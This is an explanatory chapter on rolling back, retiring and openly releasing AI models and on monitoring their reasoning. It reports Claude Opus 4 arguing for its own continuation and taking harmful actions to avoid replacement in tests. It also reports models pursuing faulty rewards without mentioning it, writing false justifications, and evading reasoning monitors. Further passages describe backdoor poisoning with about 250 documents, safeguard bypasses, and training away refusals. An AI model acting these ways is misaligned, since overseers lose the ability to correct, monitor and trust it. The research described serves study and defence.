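A rollback in 2012 went much worse for Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces the failure back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Until 2003, Knight's system for sending orders to the market used a function called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into smaller ones, counted the shares traded, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight left the unused code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

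In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order had been filled.

Staff had no written procedure for such an incident, and they tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old Power Peg code was still there, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to malfunction too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, on which it eventually lost over $460 million. It later paid another $12 million to settle the charges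 (SEC, 2013).

The engineers were going back to a version that had run safely for years. It had been safe only because no order carried the flag, and orders now did. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an old model but leaving in place new tools, wider permissions or instructions written for its successor. The old model's good record would then come from conditions that no longer exist.

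Knight's third option was to disconnect the system. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do so. During a fast failure, stopping the service is often safer than restoring an old version that nobody has tested under current conditions. Stopping also does harm, and may be unacceptable for a hospital or an emergency line. But an hour without trading would have cost Knight far less than the failure did.

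Knight had time to act before the market opened. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not review them as they arrived.

### When users want to keep the old version

In OpenAI's second episode with GPT-4o, by contrast, users demanded the return of a version the company wanted to retire. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) collected users' reactions in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. One user wrote that they relied on the old model for creative collaboration and emotional nuance, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to disrupt their work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people cancelled their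 subscriptions in protest.

Altman announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI could restore GPT-4o so quickly partly because it had kept running the model for software developers, who use a separate service. It offered GPT-4.5 only on its Pro plan because, Altman explained, that model "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models).

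OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o went more smoothly. On 29 January 2026, about six months after the failed removal, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer personalities and more settings for tone, in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, and the 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. If ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, the figure Willison gave the previous August, 0.1% would still be several hundred thousand people. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they built their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

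In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, but users got fifteen days. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives business customers somewhat more help by offering certain older models for a limited time while they adapt their work.

Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o, the model people fought to keep, sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of these failures may date from the flawed April update, but OpenAI described them as failings of the model, so the version it restored in April probably had them too. This kind of fault is difficult to correct because the people most affected by a model that encourages dependence will often be the ones who object most to its removal.

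The post on tianpan.co turns this into a general rule. Users reorganise their work around a feature, so after a few months, withdrawing it causes more disruption than launching it did. The feature can still be turned off, but nobody is willing to do it. The post offers no measurements, and the rule is probably too strong for features that few people notice. But it usefully suggests planning the withdrawal before the launch, and testing dependence by turning a feature off briefly for a small group to see how many of them can carry on without it. OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, after building a replacement that most of its users could move to.

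### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can also lead a company to withdraw a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter did not give details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

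According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that this was no great danger, because it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this too is Anthropic's account.

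Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, so the restored service was not quite the same. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, independently reports the return and describes relations between the company and the government as a fragile truce.

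The repair needed new safeguards but no change to the main model. Customers could also turn to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Few people can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the same order six months later would have hurt far more.

The episode also shows that the authority to stop a model can exist without the means to restart it. The government could have the model turned off within hours, but no agreed standard existed for judging how serious the bypass was or what repair would be enough. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could find it, and how easily they could use it.

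### Keeping the weights of retired models

Companies retire models because running them is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing the weights is much cheaper. Anthropic has therefore promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

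In tests built around fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued operation when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid being replaced. Developers correct models by replacing them, so a model that resists replacement is a serious problem. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices, alongside training, will make such behaviour less likely. It also justifies these practices by the value of old models to researchers and users, and by the possibility that the models have interests of their own, which it calls the most speculative reason.

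The promise protects the ability to bring a model back eventually, but not quickly, because it covers neither the hardware to run the model nor the instructions and filters that went with it. It also leaves out checkpoints from the middle of training, which a developer would need to return to the point just before a fault appeared. The promise would end if the company did, though a buyer might choose to continue it.

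Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to software developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. Keeping each model available adds to the cost, so the company could hardly promise it for all of them.

### Faults that older versions share

A rollback removes a fault only if the fault is newer than the version the developer goes back to. The fault may be much older than people think, because they tend to date it from when they first noticed it.

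The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately installed backdoors in models. They found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training, and that training against bad behaviour sometimes taught models to hide it better. A model can therefore pass its safety tests and still have the backdoor it had at an earlier checkpoint. The experiments do not show how often such faults arise by accident.

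An attacker may need only a few documents to install a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read, and included documents designed to create a backdoor. About 250 of these documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share of the data as 0.00016%, presumably for the largest model.

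If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, the model's size gives it little protection. Before this work, many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and says they trigger low-stakes behaviour. More complicated behaviour may need more documents, and today's leading models are much larger than those in the experiment.

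Whether a rollback removes a backdoor depends largely on when the backdoor entered the model. A backdoor that enters during pretraining is present in the finished base model and, unless later training removes it, in every version built on that base. The developer could go back through a dozen saved versions without finding a clean one.

Faults can also pass between models through training data. OpenAI's goblins spread visibly, because the examples contained the word. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through data that appears unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could pass in the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural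 traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and reports that the transfer occurs even after researchers remove references to the trait. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a news aggregator's summary, the students named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without the transfer.

If this happens in ordinary development, filtering out creature words would remove the examples that mention goblins but miss examples that look harmless and still pass on the tendency. To be safe, a developer would have to discard everything the faulty model had written.

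There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so general. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is unclear, and the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, for example two copies of GPT-4.1. This makes it more relevant to successive updates of one model than to a successor trained from scratch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that reduces computing needs by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of extra ones. If so, developers who train all of a model's weights have less to worry about. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose the details of how its training service works. The paper's challenge therefore applies mainly to findings from models with published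 weights.

### Removing a fault by further training

A developer with no clean version to go back to may still be able to train the fault away. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) gives an encouraging result for simple backdoors, which it installed in 50 training steps. One made a model write "MY NAME IS BOB" when the trigger appeared, while others made it write only in capitals or only in lower case, or gave its text a positive or negative tone. A further 20 steps of training on data aimed at removing a particular backdoor were largely enough to suppress it. The test added the trigger to 1,000 passages the model had not trained on and examined the next 25 tokens.

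This was about as easy as such a test can be, because the backdoors were new and the researchers knew every trigger. A developer facing a real attack may not know that a trigger exists. The study's larger question, whether removing one backdoor also weakens others that nobody has targeted, is therefore more useful. If it reliably does, developers could plant their own backdoors, train against them, and hope to remove an attacker's as well.

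Ordinary further training has less predictable effects. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it on tool-using agents with a range of installed backdoors. Some backdoors disappeared, some survived in part, and some persisted. Others were rerouted, which presumably means the bad behaviour came out in another form. A developer therefore cannot assume that a fault is gone because the original symptom has disappeared.

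The study's review of earlier work helps explain why results vary. Attackers can design a backdoor so that the weight changes that strengthen it point in the same direction as those for legitimate tasks. Later training on such tasks then tends to preserve the backdoor. Work from 2018 found that further training and deleting parts of the network might each fail against a sophisticated backdoor, but that doing both could weaken or remove some backdoors.

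Particle.news' *Anthropic-Led Study Finds About 250 Poisoned Documents Can Backdoor LLMs* claims that routine safety training can largely neutralise the simple backdoors in the poisoning study. This is a second-hand summary, but it fits the 20-step result. Together, the two suggest that developers can often remove a simple fault with little effort once they know what to look for. The 2024 result is still a warning about faults that somebody has tried to make durable.

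### Restoring a service and cleaning a line of models

Returning users to a good earlier version of a model restores the service, but removing the fault from every later model and dataset that inherited it is a separate task. In April 2025, OpenAI could do most of both at once because the sycophancy came from a single update and the previous version was still available. It could not do so with the goblin habit because GPT-5.5 had already inherited it.

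Without a remedy like the 20-step one, the developer has to repeat part of the training:

cost of a clean restart = cost of every training stage from the one that introduced the fault onwards

Suppose, to use invented figures, that pretraining accounts for 80% of a model's training cost and four later stages account for 5% each. If a fault entered in the last stage, the developer has to pay for 5% of the training again, or 20% if it entered in the first of the later stages. If it entered in pretraining, the developer has to repeat all of the training, and has to find the bad documents first or the new model will have the same fault. These figures leave out the cost of retraining other models that learned from this one's outputs, which could be larger.

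Few companies will pay to start over completely just to remove a minor fault. They will instead suppress it with an instruction, a filter or further training, and the fault will remain in the model line. This is usually reasonable as long as somebody remembers that the fault is there. Otherwise a later team may remove the filter because it seems to do nothing, much as Knight Capital's engineers reused a flag whose old purpose no longer seemed to matter.

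Cleaning is much easier if the developer has recorded which model generated each batch of training data, because it can then list the models that may have inherited a fault and test those. Without these records, the developer has to test every model, and if the fault's trigger is unknown, a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model doesn't have the fault.

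## Publishing a model's weights

A developer can roll back, patch or retrain only the copies of a model that it controls. When it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up control of every copy that other people make.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Most people use the leading models through a website or an API (an interface for other programs), while the weights stay on the developer's own servers. If a fault appears, the developer can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

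In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face. Other people download them and can post copies elsewhere, so deleting the original page removes only one source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. The number of people using it is probably far lower, since automated systems tend to download the same file repeatedly, but nobody could trace anywhere near that many copies.

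Once a model's weights are published, copies run on hardware that the developer cannot see. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Downloaded copies of a model don't update automatically. A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version, and conscientious users will probably switch to it, but anyone who prefers the old version, perhaps because of the fault, can keep it indefinitely. If gpt-oss had turned out to be as sycophantic as the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI could have published a replacement, but it could not have removed the faulty version from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

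Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. A user can switch off filters that run alongside the model. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but further training can do it, sometimes by accident when someone adapts the model to a harmless task. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People can copy and alter these versions in turn, so a fault in the original may persist in versions its developer doesn't know about.

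Openly releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but people can still correct some of the model's faults. A bug that annoys users will mostly disappear once a fixed version is out, because users want the fix, but a capability that criminals find useful will remain in use.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can do little after a release, so researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage beforehand. One is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

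The researchers' strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to re-examine the suspicious documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

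The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology related to weapons. In one of the two question formats, they did no better than guessing. These questions covered material that is fairly harmless in itself but that someone working on a weapon would need to understand. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. A likely reason is that those safeguards mostly train a model not to use knowledge that is still there to recover, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

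There are several limits to this result:

- The filtered models could still answer the questions when they were handed a document containing the answer, as a search tool might do. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences held once the researchers had also trained the model further.
- Ten thousand steps is not very many. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They think that collecting good training material may be the real obstacle for an attacker, since the relatively harmless research collection they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make.
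- The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions say little about whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests.

OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss had less effect. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data was not halved. These findings are compatible, since a model trained on half of the textbooks on a subject may still learn the subject.

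Filtering is likely to be hardest in cybersecurity. Offensive hacking and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, so Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate them as an open question. A model with no knowledge of how attackers break into software will not be much good at securing it.

### Safeguards that resist alteration

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Papers proposing such methods often report that the safeguards withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent tests have found them less durable, and Casper and colleagues put the best result at several hundred training steps. They also note that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

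It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Even thousands of steps of further training may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. And because the developer can't strengthen a safeguard after releasing the weights, it has to withstand attacks that people invent years later as well as those known on the day of release.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could alter such a model but not build one. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals without harming its abilities,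 then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

The altered model improved considerably in biology. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by the outside evaluator SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with web browsing. Training for hacking made little difference. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

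OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results in deciding on the release. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

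This was much better than testing only the version that OpenAI meant to publish, which is what most developers of open models report. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had published tests of this kind before release. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also ran the tests and judged the results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more harmful capability out of the model. They did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

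The results also show only what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025, and anyone can now try newer methods and tools on the same weights. If later tests found that a hosted model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could restrict it, but with gpt-oss, OpenAI would only be able to warn people.

### The case for release

Publishing weights also helps people find and fix faults. Researchers outside the company can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and see what changes. DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety researchers to study a model close to the frontier, and some of AISI's work on model transparency requires access to weights. Access to OpenAI's weights would help settle the dispute about subliminal learning. Outsiders who find a fault in an open model can repair their own copy without waiting for the developer to acknowledge it.

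Open weights also give users a version that no supplier can withdraw. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who were upset to lose it could have kept running it or paid someone else to. A business running an open model on its own machines would be unaffected if a government made the developer switch off its service, as happened with Claude Fable 5. But the developer also couldn't withdraw a model that encourages delusion or dependence, so it would stay available to the people it harms.

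Publishing a model's weights also makes power less concentrated, because people do not have to accept one company's terms. A hospital or a small country can adapt an open model to its own needs without sending any data abroad. Open models can also be very cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. Attackers benefit from the lower prices too. Publishing a model does not give anyone the money and data centres needed to train the next one, so it spreads the use of AI more than control over how AI develops.

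### What a release adds

Probably the most influential argument used to justify particular releases is that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. If a criminal can already download a model that is just as good, releasing another makes little difference.

This depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged 8 points, or four months, which is similar to the difference in points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI looked only at hacking and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and just under seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a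 running list of its findings, includes a newer estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

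I would not read a trend into these figures, because the tests differ.

 
They do agree that whatever the best closed models can do, open models can usually do within a year.

This weakens the marginal-risk argument for a leading open model. A closed model may have had the same ability for months, but behind filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, and the open release has none of these safeguards. The added risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, reasoning that attackers can trick a hosted model or split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. As hosted safeguards improve, such comparisons will understate the added risk of an open release more and more.

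The argument is much stronger for a model that trails other open models. It also has some force for a company deciding alone whether to publish, because a competitor will probably release something similar within months, so holding back mainly delays the availability of such a model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. It warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking abilities jumped sharply in April 2026.

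Defenders may badly need this time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

Marginal risk can also stay small at every release while the total keeps growing. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the best open model's score on some dangerous skill by less than 5 points, and ten releases each raise it by 3. All ten are allowed, and the score ends up 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues give essentially this warning about their own argument, and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. A developer that takes this seriously needs a limit on absolute risk above which it will not publish a model, whatever its competitors have done.

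### Releasing in stages

Developers can learn more before they publish a full model by releasing it in stages. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Citing concerns about misuse, OpenAI at first published only the smallest version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, but after each one it could still withhold the more capable versions that remained.

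Developers now more often first offer a model through their own servers, where they can still withdraw access. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, came out on 23 July. The agencies found Kimi K3 far behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So outside testers can learn something useful within a week, but in this case only four days remained to act on the findings before the planned release of the weights.

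The French company Mistral followed a similar plan with Mistral Large 4. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on Hugging Face on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights, and the examples in its documentation run it on eight chips. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The company says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure applies to the model as published, and the licence allows users to train it further. Mistral also acknowledges that Chinese open models score higher on a general index, which supports a marginal-risk argument for releasing this one.

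The preview lasted 23 days, with 16 full working days between its opening and the release. That is fewer than the 20 in the EU's code of practice, though testers may have had access before the preview began. A promised publication date also makes a preview less useful, because a company that finds a problem can act on it only by breaking its promise.

A developer that previews a model on its own servers can learn how people use it but not how they might alter it. It could learn more about alterations by letting customers train the model further on its servers and monitoring what they make. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's servers so that nobody else can run all of it. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Both arrangements would give the developer more information while it can still change its mind,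 which is why delay has quasi-option value.

### What a legal recall can achieve

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

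The provider of a hosted model can do all of this by switching off the service. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own download page, shut down its API and ask Hugging Face and known customers to remove their copies. Many European businesses would probably cooperate to protect their reputations and avoid legal trouble. A recall could therefore work fairly well against a fault that harms the people using the model. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because people who intend to misuse the model would keep their copies, and many of them would be outside the EU.

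The Commission's power is therefore most useful before the weights are published, when restricting a release can still prevent copies from being made. To use it then, the Commission needs evidence of danger while the model is still in preview, a period that may last only weeks. The threat of a fine may also make a provider more careful before release.

The Act exempts open models from some requirements unless they pose systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. news.at could not determine from Mistral's documents how Mistral Large 4 is classified.

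### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights can have the same result as publishing them. A thief can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Thieves may prefer to keep a valuable model to themselves, so a stolen model may spread less than a published one. But the developer may not know about the theft, and the public gets none of the benefits of open weights.

Barnett, who argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI, thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading if only a small group had them. They would still struggle to confirm that no other copies existed, because nobody can yet verify that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training makes this harder by creating many copies on different chips and many saved checkpoints. A developer needs those checkpoints for rollbacks but also has to guard every one.

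## Reasoning that developers cannot read

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still withdraw or retrain the model, but it has to notice a fault first. In reasoning models, one of the best places to look is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some training and design decisions make this text less informative, and developers have sometimes made those decisions by accident.

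### What the text reveals and what it leaves out

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. To produce each token, a transformer passes information once through a fixed stack of layers. Information from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only through the text, which the model processes again before producing the next token. A model therefore needs the text as working memory for long calculations, as a person needs paper for long division.

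Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by around forty researchers from AI companies and elsewhere. They add that models first learn to write from human text, so they mostly use words in their ordinary meanings. On hard tasks, then, some of the reasoning has to appear in writing, and people can usually understand it. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors can make use of this tendency, but it is not guaranteed to last.

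Reasoning text helps people notice and diagnose faults. Models that exploit flaws in a test have often written something like "Let's hack" beforehand. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this as the agent works and block the action. If an agent sends money to a stranger, the payment record shows only the payment, but the reasoning may show that the agent was following an instruction planted on a website. Reasoning text can also reveal that a test was broken, or that the model knew it was being tested. It would probably have helped less with the OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins, since a model can have a verbal habit without planning it.

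However, the record is incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for them. The percentages may make the written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures.

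A monitor doesn't need a complete record. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind a score that OpenAI uses, argues for asking only whether an observer can identify the things that matter, such as whether an action will cause harm. Researchers call this monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) applies the word to everything a monitor might examine, including a model's actions and outputs. Reasoning text has been valuable by this standard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

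But extra text can also mislead a monitor. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI did not publish the number of records, so the result may not hold more widely. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse, or models from the same family may share blind spots, a risk that AISI raises. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

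### Training that makes the text less informative

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways developers could lose this evidence. One is much more training that rewards only the final result. Earlier models learned almost everything from text that people had written or judged, which kept their own writing readable. Rewarding only results does nothing to keep it readable, and earlier experiments found that it could make models drift away from legible English.

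A model's written reasoning can also stay legible but stop being useful. Yan and Hewitt (2026) show this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open-weight models with deliberately faulty rewards. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another rewarded the model for rating Gemini's responses above Claude's, although people liked them equally. A third rewarded code that passed some of its tests and failed others.

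By the end of training, the models given the faulty reward produced the behaviour it favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models given the correct reward. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. On the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. Nobody had rewarded the models for hiding anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly discusses the instructions in its prompt, and can learn to pursue the reward without discussing it.

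These rewards are probably cruder than the errors a developer would make by accident, since few companies would reward code for failing its tests. But large training programmes contain many tasks, and nobody can check every reward perfectly.

A developer can also damage the evidence by scoring the reasoning text itself. If it penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may stop writing such reasoning but keep behaving the same way. Developers have good reasons to score the text, such as making it shorter, removing offensive content or rewarding valid steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that scoring it could make some models safer, perhaps by enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

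A model's reasoning can also come under indirect pressure to look good. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may also make the reasoning more pleasing. Showing the reasoning to users would let them report problems, but it would also give the company a commercial reason to make the reasoning presentable. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing it.

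### Accidental scoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed reasoning text to the process that scores training attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three cases from Anthropic's own reports. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. OpenAI's case became public later, and Redwood staff reviewed an early draft of the company's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

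| Developer | Models | Share of training affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | No figure given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A technical error |
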